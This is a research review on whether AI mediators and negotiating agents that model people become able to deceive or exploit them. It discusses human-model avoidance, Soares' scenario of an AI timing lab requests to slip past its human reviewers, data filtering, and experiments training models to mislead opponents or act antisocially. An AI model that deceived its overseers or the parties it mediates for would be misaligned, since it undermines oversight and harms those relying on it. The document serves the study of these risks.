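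An earlier account of the same programme, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggests asking for predictions that assume nobody will see them. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions by cutting the path from prediction to outcome at its start, whereas LCDT cuts it at the end. A mediator could use such predictions to estimate what would happen without its help, but not to choose between proposals, because a proposal that nobody sees has no effect.

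A separate program would have to choose a proposal by using the predictor to estimate how the parties would respond to each option, then picking the best one. Bengio and colleagues want any such planning to happen in code that people can inspect, with the predictor also estimating the risk of harm before anything goes ahead. This makes the planner's objective easier to check than one hidden in a neural network, but also easy to change. A program looking for the worst deal a party would accept could use the same predictor, and the proof does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm.

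## The proposal to build AI without models of people

An honest predictor of people's behaviour would be as useful to a hostile planner as to a friendly one, so a more drastic remedy is never to build the predictor. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urged AI safety researchers to work more on systems without "human models", meaning models that an AI learns from what people say, do or approve of, including imitations of how people think. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, but their argument also applies to mediators, because a counterpart model of a person is a human model.

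### The case against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system, and engineers test it on invented cities before using it on a real one. They can judge only whether its designs look good to them. If the AI knows about transport but not about engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it can also predict what the engineers will approve, it may produce designs that look better to them than they are.

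Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the AI has learned which flaws the engineers overlook and gets 80% of the bad designs past them, that chance falls to 53%. The engineers would then approve 85 designs out of 100 instead of 55, so the AI would seem to them to have improved.

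Removing the human model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI may end up with a version whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward unnoticed flaws is weaker, because it acts only when someone revises the system, not each time the system works on a design.

In mediation, the parties' consent is the main evidence that a proposal is good for them. A mediator that chooses proposals by predicting consent weakens that evidence. The Habermas Machine has this problem because it selects statements by predicted approval, and its makers then measured its success largely by approval.

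The second concern is mistakes in building the AI. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, an AI that solves abstract puzzles will do something useless or strange, but an AI with a detailed model of what people value might pursue what they most want to avoid, much as a change of sign turns Ortega and Legg's friendly environment into a hostile one. An AI that cares about people's values also gives outsiders something to threaten. An AI with a good model of human psychology can work out which mistakes its overseers will make. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn modelling into manipulation.

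They add two more speculative worries. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might develop agents inside itself, though they think human models increase the second risk only slightly. They don't treat any of this as decisive. They advise modeling people very well or not at all, and choosing early between the two.

### What would be left for such an AI to do

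Kumar and Garrabrant also list the difficulties with their proposal. It is unclear how to get much benefit from an AI that knows nothing about what people want, even if it is very good at proving theorems. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and people who do this usually leave out things they care about. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to make an AI capable.

The last difficulty is that an AI can form models of people implicitly. A transit system is built for passengers, so its specification contains a good deal of information about them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever composed them.

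The first difficulty almost rules out using such an AI as a mediator, because most of a mediator's job is predicting what people will accept. An AI without human models could still help with the technical parts of a dispute, such as finding every shift pattern that would keep a hospital ward staffed. The nurses and managers would then do their own bargaining. But even a rule that nobody works more than three nights in a row contains some information about nurses, and a long list of such rules would contain a lot.

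### Human oversight needs human models

Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in February 2021. By then, he had come to use "close" mainly to mean that an overseer couldn't tell modeling people apart from manipulating them, though he still thought a system could slip from one into the other. An overseer might be able to check whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. But if the AI is supposed to think about people, the overseer has to distinguish legitimate thoughts about them from manipulative ones, which Garrabrant considered nearly hopeless.

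Shah agreed that this was harder, but he was more optimistic about oversight and thought that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much of it. Overseers can judge an AI by its results alone, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judging only its results in physics need not teach the AI much about people, but judging its reasoning teaches it what its overseers consider good reasoning. An AI kept ignorant of people would therefore have to learn to reason without this guidance, and might reach the right answers by methods nobody understands or wants.

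How much feedback on reasoning teaches an AI about people depends on the task. Shah guessed, with numbers he said he had made up, that it might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten but add only 1% in a sales or marketing AI, which has to model people anyway. A mediator is much closer to the sales AI, so overseeing its reasoning would add little to what it already knows about people. The case for giving up that oversight is therefore weak.

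Shah also doubted that an AI would stay ignorant of people. A moderately superhuman science AI might be safe because it knew too little about people to deceive them. A far more capable one that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the people around it, and could learn quickly. Shah thought a plan built on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as Garrabrant's. Garrabrant claimed only that his route had different kinds of risk and that too few people were studying it; he didn't claim it was likely to succeed. Both advised favoring tasks such as physics over tasks that reward manipulation when building AI.

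A commenter on the 2019 post objected that the argument from closeness in design space would rule out too much. Suppose a data scientist trains a simple statistical model on police records to predict which crimes detectives can solve, so that they waste less time on the others. By that reasoning, the police should drop the project because the model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

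The model is harmless by itself, because it has no objective and takes no actions. But with a few more lines of code, a program could use it to search over the details a burglar controls, such as the hour and the type of building, for the burglary least likely to be solved. The search might not work well, since the records would contain few crimes planned to defeat such a model, and its predictions could fail on those. So the example shows that a prediction can pose little danger when no system uses it to plan or act. It is less reassuring about a mediator, which already searches over its own actions. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI operating in the real world will probably learn about people whatever its designers intend, so they will have to make human models safe anyway.

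### Harmless steps that add up to deception

Developers usually let an AI learn about people and then train it not to deceive them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this training can fail even if it blocks every thought that looks deceptive.

In his example, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The AI then checks its latest and longest set of instructions for flaws by simplifying the plan and looking for problems in the simple version, a general method that has worked before. It notices that longer instructions have caused longer delays, and estimates that this set has a more than 1% chance of tying up the laboratory for 200 years.

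The delays really come from people reading the instructions and deciding whether to allow them. The AI has no record of the instructions they rejected, because its developers left those cases out of its memory to avoid teaching it to resist interruption. It investigates the delays as it would any other obstacle, and finds that they depend on how unusual the instructions are and on which questions the operators have been asking that day. At this point it starts to think about the operators' scrutiny, and the mechanism shuts those thoughts down.

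Another part of the AI, which restarts stalled work, detects only that a useful line of thought keeps stopping. It tries a second general method, translating the problem into a network of points and weighted links, a format the AI uses for strategy games and for routing data. The operators become points, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a set of weights. A brute-force search finds the answer, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and then the long one on a particular day of the week. The AI has found a way past its reviewers without having a thought that the mechanism recognised as deceptive. When it translates the answer back into ordinary terms, it also discovers that it can't have certain thoughts, and starts trying to fix this.

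Something similar could happen in a negotiation. Suppose an AI mediator's objective rewards quick agreements, and its training stops it from reasoning about hiding terms from anyone. It might learn that drafts with long annexes take longer to sign, but that the delay is shorter when the annexes arrive separately, late on a Friday. It could treat this purely as a scheduling problem, even though the delay is shorter because the union's lawyer reads less of what arrives that way.

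Soares argues that deception is useful because of facts about the world, and that a good problem-solver is good at discovering useful facts. Training an AI not to think directly about deceiving people causes little loss of ability, but training it not to look at a problem from a new angle would severely limit it. He sees two possible solutions. One is to make deception useless for the AI's goals, which LCDT attempts by having the agent ignore its influence on people's decisions. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that leads to deception, which would require a much deeper understanding of its thinking than training against visible deception does.

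Soares calls his own story fanciful. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who read a draft, asked why the AI would use a network search when more mundane ways around the block should be easier to find. That is a fair criticism of the example, but an easier way around would make the problem worse. A more serious weakness is that Soares has no measurements, so he shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is. A later reviewer found the post very influential but wanted a version that relied less on stories.

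One commenter thought the AI in the example was bound to fail because it applies all its intelligence to the bacterium and none to being honest. The commenter argued that an AI that actively wanted to be honest would use the same problem-solving methods to find and remove anything in its plans that might mislead people. Another commenter replied that an AI can't hold such a goal reliably until it understands itself and human intentions well, and by then it may already be dangerous.

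Someone else suggested judging whole plans instead of blocking thoughts. A checker would translate each plan into plain terms and consider it from several angles, so that the network search would not hide what would happen to the operators. This seems the most promising reply, provided that the checker keeps up as the AI invents new methods. But the checker would need to predict what the operators would notice and believe, as the shielding method for small games did, so it would depend on the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

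### Removing facts from the training data

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI raised in a computer-generated world to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's general-purpose AI systems are trained the second way. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and it has no separate model of its counterparts that a designer could leave out. The obvious way to keep it from learning something is to remove the relevant text before training.

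O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their simplest and strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A gentler version passed suspicious documents to a second model for review. The tests used questions about related but less dangerous knowledge:

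| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, choosing from a list of answers | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Biology questions, scoring each answer separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| Average of the two biology tests | 39.66% | 29.90% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions, so the filter removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing while barely reducing its general ability. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of text, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand. Some of those protections failed even when the further training was unrelated to biology.

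However, the filtered models could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood further training combined with such a prompt.

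In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

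### Why understanding people is harder to remove

Facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, which tend to use distinctive words that a filter can look for, such as "pathogen". No such word identifies the documents that show people acting on false beliefs. A model could learn that people do this from novels, court reports, customer complaints, or a physics paper that explains why an earlier researcher misread a result. A filter strict enough to remove all of these sources would leave very little text written by or about people.

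A model can also learn from small traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They also point out that their filter detects text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model good at medicine. This mismatch is probably much greater for a social skill, since a story can teach a reader how people bluff without mentioning bluffing.

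Some evidence suggests that a language model's understanding of people is closely tied to its understanding of language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind alongside pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, better performance on one tended to go with better performance on the other (a correlation of 0.68).

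Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside 20 of the models for the units most involved in theory of mind. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. In a matching story, a bus timetable is out of date and the model has to say what it shows, which also involves false information but nobody's beliefs. The researchers switched off units that responded differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units. On average, this made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, and by more than switching off the same number of unrelated units did.

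If this holds, a mediator that couldn't work out what people believe would also be worse at understanding what they say, including hints, irony and polite refusals. The evidence is only suggestive, because only some methods of locating the units produced the effect, and switching the units off did not clearly harm pragmatic reasoning more than performance on basic language tests. It also made the models worse at keeping track of objects, so the shared units may not be specifically social. Damaging a trained model can't show what a model would have learned from different data.

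Designers might still filter out explicit instruction in manipulation, such as manuals of high-pressure selling or accounts of how confidence tricks work. This material is closer to precise knowledge, like facts about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such knowledge but not for general tendencies, because models trained on text without toxic language did not become reliably harder to turn toxic. A willingness to exploit people seems closer to a tendency, so filtering might not prevent it. A mediator that had never read about confidence tricks might also fail to notice when one party was using one on the other.

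### Withholding only the other party's data

A weaker restriction would let a negotiating AI keep its general understanding of people but give it no data on the person it faces. This is much easier than filtering, because the designer only has to keep certain files away from the AI. It would still limit what the AI could gain at the other person's expense. Suppose the AI is selling something that costs it nothing, and its only information about buyers is that the most each will pay is equally likely to be 60, 80 or 100. If it can make one offer, its best price is 60, which every buyer accepts. A price of 80 would bring in 53 on average, and a price of 100 only 33. If it had each buyer's limit, it would charge exactly that and earn 80 on average, so withholding the limits saves buyers an average of 20.

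Most of this protection disappears once the two sides start talking. If the AI can ask for 100, then 80, then 60, and each buyer accepts the first price within their limit, it again earns 80 on average. A buyer who expected the price to fall would hold out, so the AI would also have to judge how patient people are, but that is part of the general understanding it has kept. The AI can learn even more from messages than from refusals, as Bergen and Kraus's mediator did when it learned students' priorities from one short conversation.

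The result of the open-book biology test applies even more strongly to negotiation. In the test, somebody had to find the missing passage and put it in the prompt, whereas a counterpart in a negotiation supplies the missing facts by taking part. A designer can slow this down by limiting the number of offers, deleting records between sessions and blocking searches for the person's name. A mediator can also ask narrower questions, as DiBS does by asking only for directions. Each of these measures makes it harder to find a deal that suits both sides.

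Keeping the data separate gives the parties some control over who uses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without sensitive knowledge, then give it access to a database of that knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A mediation service could similarly store each party's priorities outside the model and release them only to a mediator whose objective both parties had checked. Anyone trying to turn that mediator against a party would then have to get access to the data as well as change the mediator's objective, at least until the party had said enough to make the data unnecessary.

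## Experiments on whether modelling a counterpart brings the ability to mislead it

Kumar and Garrabrant argued that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but did not test this experimentally. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, trained language models in a game where one side has to deceive the other. They rewarded some models only for working out what their opponent knew and others only for misleading it, then measured both skills in every model.

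### A game that rewards consistent lies

In one scenario, an attacker wants to find out which team Diana works in. Her company's divisions contain departments, which contain teams, and both the attacker and the defender have a full chart of this structure. The defender knows that Diana is in the Operations division, the Support department and the Escalation team. The attacker may already know part of this, and the defender has to find out how much.

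The defender wins if the attacker ends the conversation confident of a wrong answer, without learning any new facts. The attacker keeps a trust score, lowers it whenever the defender is evasive or contradicts something the attacker knows, and ends the conversation when the score reaches zero. For example, if the attacker already knows that Diana is in Operations, a defender that says "Research" reveals that it is lying. The defender does better to confirm Operations and then name Logistics, the wrong department.

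The main defender was Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker. The inference reward was 1 if the defender correctly estimated what the attacker had known at the start, and the fooling reward was 1 if the defender won. The judge of each reward had no access to the information that decided the other. Training used 225 scenarios and testing used another 75, with these results:

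| Defender | Fooled the attacker, all scenarios | Fooled attackers with prior knowledge | Inferred the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 36.0% | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Rewarded for inference only | 43.6% | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Rewarded for fooling only | 46.7% | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Rewarded for both | 51.3% | 42.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without this training | 57.8% | 34.4% | 48.9% |

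Rewarding Qwen only for inference tripled its success at fooling attackers who had some prior knowledge, and rewarding it only for fooling attackers raised its inference accuracy by 13 percentage points. Training Ministral, a model of about the same size, on inference raised its success against attackers with prior knowledge from 11.5% to 62.5%, slightly more than training it to fool them did.

However, every trained defender had a prompt telling it to mislead the attacker, including those rewarded only for inference. So the experiment shows that learning to infer beliefs makes a model with a deceptive goal better at deceiving, but not that a model trained to understand people starts deceiving them. This is still bad news for a designer who relies on a cooperative objective, because a prompt was enough to give the defenders a deceptive goal.

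The link from fooling to inference is less surprising. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite an old argument in psychology that deliberate deception requires theory of mind, because the deceiver's plan depends on another person's false belief. They also review doubts about whether the usual tests measure theory of mind in language models. GPT-3.5 could predict that someone would be fooled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. The belief-steering game is harder to pass from memory, because the defender has to draw out a new opponent's beliefs and then use them.

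### Information about the counterpart and skill at deceiving it

Xiao and colleagues also told an untrained Qwen defender what the attacker knew. Its success against informed attackers rose from 16.7% to 59.4%, more than any of the training achieved. The same help raised Gemini 3 Pro's success across all scenarios from 58.7% to 99.3%. Like the Conditional Deviator in Diplomacy, these models could already exploit an accurate prediction, and mainly needed help making one. This strengthens the case for withholding each party's confidential information from a mediator until the mediator needs it, since a general-purpose model may need little more than that information to deceive the parties.

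Some of the improvement in fooling the counterpart may have come from changes other than better inference, such as keeping the conversation going for longer. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the training without the prompt's advice on strategy, rewarding inference raised success across all scenarios from 28.0% to 34.7%, about as large a gain as before, but inference accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 29.3%.

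Skill at inference and skill at fooling also diverged in some cases. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen on inference for 50% longer, it did little but ask questions, and its overall success at fooling fell to 26.0%, below its starting rate. Training directly on fooling also mattered more against warier opponents. Against an attacker that had been warned about deceptive tactics, the model rewarded for inference succeeded 29.2% of the time and the one rewarded for fooling 40.6%.

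Inferring what a counterpart knows does not help to mislead one who knows nothing. The published rates imply that Qwen, when simply told to give wrong answers, fooled nearly every attacker without prior knowledge but only 4.2% of the others. In an early version of the game without a shared chart, Gemini 3 Pro fooled every attacker because it could invent answers that nobody could check. Preventing a planner from modelling its counterpart therefore does little to protect a counterpart that has no information of its own.

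Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that others could build similar scenarios with "flipped objectives". Their defender lies to protect private information, but the same training could produce a mediator that finds out what a union already knows about a company's finances and then misstates the rest. They reply that language models can already produce misleading text without this training. That is true, but the untrained models were much worse at misleading people who could detect the deception.

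### Exploitation without lying

If a model uses different internal mechanisms to exploit people and to deceive them, a designer might be able to remove one and keep the rest. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for such a separation in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They had the model answer personality questionnaires as a manipulative person and then as a kind one, and picked three features that were more active in the first case, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

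Berg and Lulla then strengthened these features while the model rated what it would do in twelve everyday situations, on a scale where 5 is the most antisocial answer. Its average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its rating for reporting a colleague's mistake for its own advantage rose from 2 to 4, and its rating for letting a profitable misunderstanding continue rose from 2 to 3.6. On a separate questionnaire, its callousness score roughly doubled, while its self-reported ability to read other people's emotions fell only slightly. But its answers to the two questions about deception, which concerned letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, stayed at 1. Its choices in six games where it could lie to another player didn't change either.

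The evidence that deception is separate is thin. The model made the same choices in the six games even when prompted to be deeply Machiavellian, so those games may be unable to detect a change. The strengthened features also made the model more willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Most people would call that deception, and many would say the same of letting a misunderstanding continue. The experiment used one model, with five runs per condition, and recorded the model's answers about what it would do.

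The model could choose deceptive answers, but strengthening the three features didn't make it do so. Under the Machiavellian prompt, its average for the twelve situations was 4.83, which is possible only if both deception questions scored at least 3. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have specifically targeted lying. If so, a test that checks a mediator only for lies could miss that it has become more willing to take advantage of people in other ways.

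### Similar competitive play, different cooperation

A much larger comparison also found that models with similar strategic skills differed widely in how often they cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and repeated dilemmas. The models had similar competitiveness scores (0.28 to 0.38) and were fairly similar at coordinating with others and anticipating their reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

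These rates measure what the models tend to do, which can reveal little about what they are able to do. In the repeated games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth and last, when nobody could retaliate. The first nine rounds alone would not have shown this. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

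Developers can change this tendency without meaning to. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several generations, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If a company tests a cooperative negotiating agent and then updates its underlying model, the agent could negotiate very differently.

The comparison between models is uneven, however. Nine of the larger models played only against programmed strategies, once per condition, while the other sixteen also played against one another. A model that reciprocates cooperation will have a different rate depending on its opponent. The games also used neutral labels and short prompts, so the same models might behave differently in a real negotiation.

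In the earlier experiments, a prompt alone turned cooperative negotiators adversarial, but training can make a cooperative tendency harder to override with instructions. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), two groups of 100 agents traded resources in a simulated world under a prompt telling them to exploit one another. Agents already fine-tuned to cooperate completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for agents without that training. But the fine-tuned agents may still have been able to exploit their partners, and further training might have brought out that ability.

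### Agents trained only on a shared reward

The general-purpose models in these experiments had all learned from human text, which contains many examples of bluffing and betrayal. A cleaner experiment would train an agent only to maximise a reward it shared with its partners and test it in competitive games. Researchers would then briefly retrain it to compete and compare it with an agent given only the retraining. If the first agent learned to compete much faster, cooperative training would have given it much of what an adversary needs.

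No published study appears to have carried out this whole experiment. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, come closest, although they too started with a language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one copy only on a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. The players spend limited hints to help each other play cards in the right order, and they all receive the same score. Other copies trained only on tic-tac-toe or on Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards. The table gives the average result in each game, and for the competitive games it averages over playing first and second:

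| Game | Before training | Trained on Hanabi | Trained on tic-tac-toe | Trained on Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Hanabi (maximum 4) | 1.20 | 2.22 | 2.02 | 1.80 |
| Tic-tac-toe | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Connect Four | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Leduc poker | −0.66 | −0.57 | −0.61 | −0.39 |

Training on Hanabi nearly doubled the model's Hanabi score but barely affected its competitive play, except in Leduc poker, where the result is hard to interpret because the model did better playing second and worse playing first. Training on competitive games produced 59% to 80% of the improvement in Hanabi that training on Hanabi itself did. Training on competitive games therefore seems to have helped the model cooperate more than training on Hanabi helped it compete. Some of this may come from learning to follow the rules, since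 a single invalid answer in Hanabi reduces the score to zero.

These results are weak evidence that cooperative training is safe. The poker opponents played an equilibrium strategy, which no player can beat on average, so the test could not show whether Hanabi training had made the model better at exploiting a naive opponent. The test also left out the retraining step, so it did not measure how quickly the cooperative model could have become a good competitor.

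An older experiment had most of the ingredients for that step. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 to divide books, hats and balls with a copy of itself. If X is a player's own score and Y is the other player's, each player's reward was

X + λY,

where λ = 1 makes the game fully cooperative, λ = 0 makes each player care only about itself, and λ = −1 makes one player's gain the other's loss. They trained separate models for each value and don't report how a model trained with one value played under another.

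Much of what Liao and colleagues' models learned from cooperative play would probably carry over to selfish play. Before training, only 6.8% of games ended in a valid agreement. Afterwards, more than 90% did, both in the cooperative game and in the one where each player cared only about itself. The researchers found no sign that training had taught high-level negotiating tactics. The most useful lesson was therefore how to complete a deal, and a cooperative model retrained to be selfish would already know that.

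Training with λ = −1 largely failed. The models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but not with GPT-4, and in early trials they often failed to reach agreements with people. This makes sense because in such a game, any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one. Both get zero by refusing, so a purely hostile negotiator can gain only if its partner misjudges the deal.

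*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another possible starting point. To test how much damage a cooperative team can withstand, one member is trained as a traitor on the team's reward with its sign reversed, while its teammates' policies stay fixed. A researcher could measure what the traitor had learned from cooperation by running the procedure twice, starting once from a cooperative policy and once from an untrained one.

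### One counterpart model for a friendly and a hostile policy

In small games, researchers have already built a cooperative agent and a hostile one from the same counterpart model. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start with an agent that learns to predict its counterpart's reply r(a) to each of its own actions a. The agent also learns a value function Q, which estimates its long-term reward from the two players' actions. Because it can't observe the counterpart's rewards, it estimates them by swapping the roles in its own value function. In simplified form, it scores each action by

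Q(a, r(a)) + α·Q(r(a), a) for the cooperative policy, and

Q(a, r(a)) − α·Q(r(a), a) for the hostile one.

The first term is the agent's own prospects, the second is its estimate of the counterpart's, and α sets the weight on the second. Suppose α is 1 and the two play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Baumann and colleagues' payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). If the agent expects cooperation, then under the cooperative policy cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the agent cooperates. Under the hostile policy, cooperating scores 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting scores 4 − 0 = 4, so the agent defects.

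A cooperative agent that expects its counterpart to defect still prefers to cooperate, because the joint payoff is 4 (0 + 4) if it cooperates and 2 (1 + 1) if it defects. This makes it easy to exploit. In repeated play against an ordinary self-interested learner, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and its opponent 3.7. Garcia Segura and colleagues' steering model had the same weakness when they rewarded it with both players' total payoff.

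The remedy was to give the agent the hostile policy as well. It cooperates until its counterpart's moves fall too far short of what it expects from a cooperative partner, then turns hostile for a fixed number of steps before cooperating again. With this rule, the two players together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 per round, compared with 2 when two self-interested learners played each other. Much like DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy, the agent achieves cooperation while having a well-developed ability to do harm.

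Changing the sign doesn't turn a finished cooperator into an adversary at once, because the agent still has to learn the hostile policy. But it can keep its counterpart model and value function. The role swap limits the method to games where both players have the same actions and broadly similar interests. A mediator between a landlord and a tenant would need to know something about tenants before it could estimate the tenant's losses by imagining itself in the tenant's place.

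Learning to exploit others can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents first learned to identify varied opponents and play the best response to each. Other agents then learned to extort these adaptable players. When two extortionists met, their attempts to shape each other's behaviour pushed both towards cooperation. The same skill therefore led to exploitation or cooperation depending on the opponent.

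### Why a good partner may be a weak adversary

An agent trained only with helpful partners learns to rely on their help. After Hanabi training, Yuan and colleagues' model inferred that a partner who had revealed the model's only red card might want it to play that card. This inference is sensible in Hanabi because a partner gains nothing by giving a misleading hint. A poker player who treated an opponent's bet as helpful advice would soon lose chips, because the bet may be a bluff.

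Cooperative training also gives an agent no practice at much of what an adversary has to do, such as concealing its plans, spotting lies or predicting how someone will react to being cheated. Its partners never refuse a good proposal out of suspicion. The agent's model of its counterpart may therefore be accurate for partners who share its goal but badly wrong for anyone who resists.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, can make the skill narrower still. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) set researchers the task of reaching a high joint score through self-play alone, which leaves the players free to invent private signals. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 separate training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi. Players from different runs could fail together because they had learned different meanings for the same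 signal. An agent that can't understand a cooperative partner from another run is unlikely to outwit an opponent it hasn't trained with.

This weakness would not last long in a working mediator. Parties to real disputes exaggerate, withhold information and bluff about walking away. A mediator that took every statement as a helpful hint would be easy to manipulate, so its developers would have to train it on such behaviour. That training would give it much of the experience it did not get from cooperative partners.
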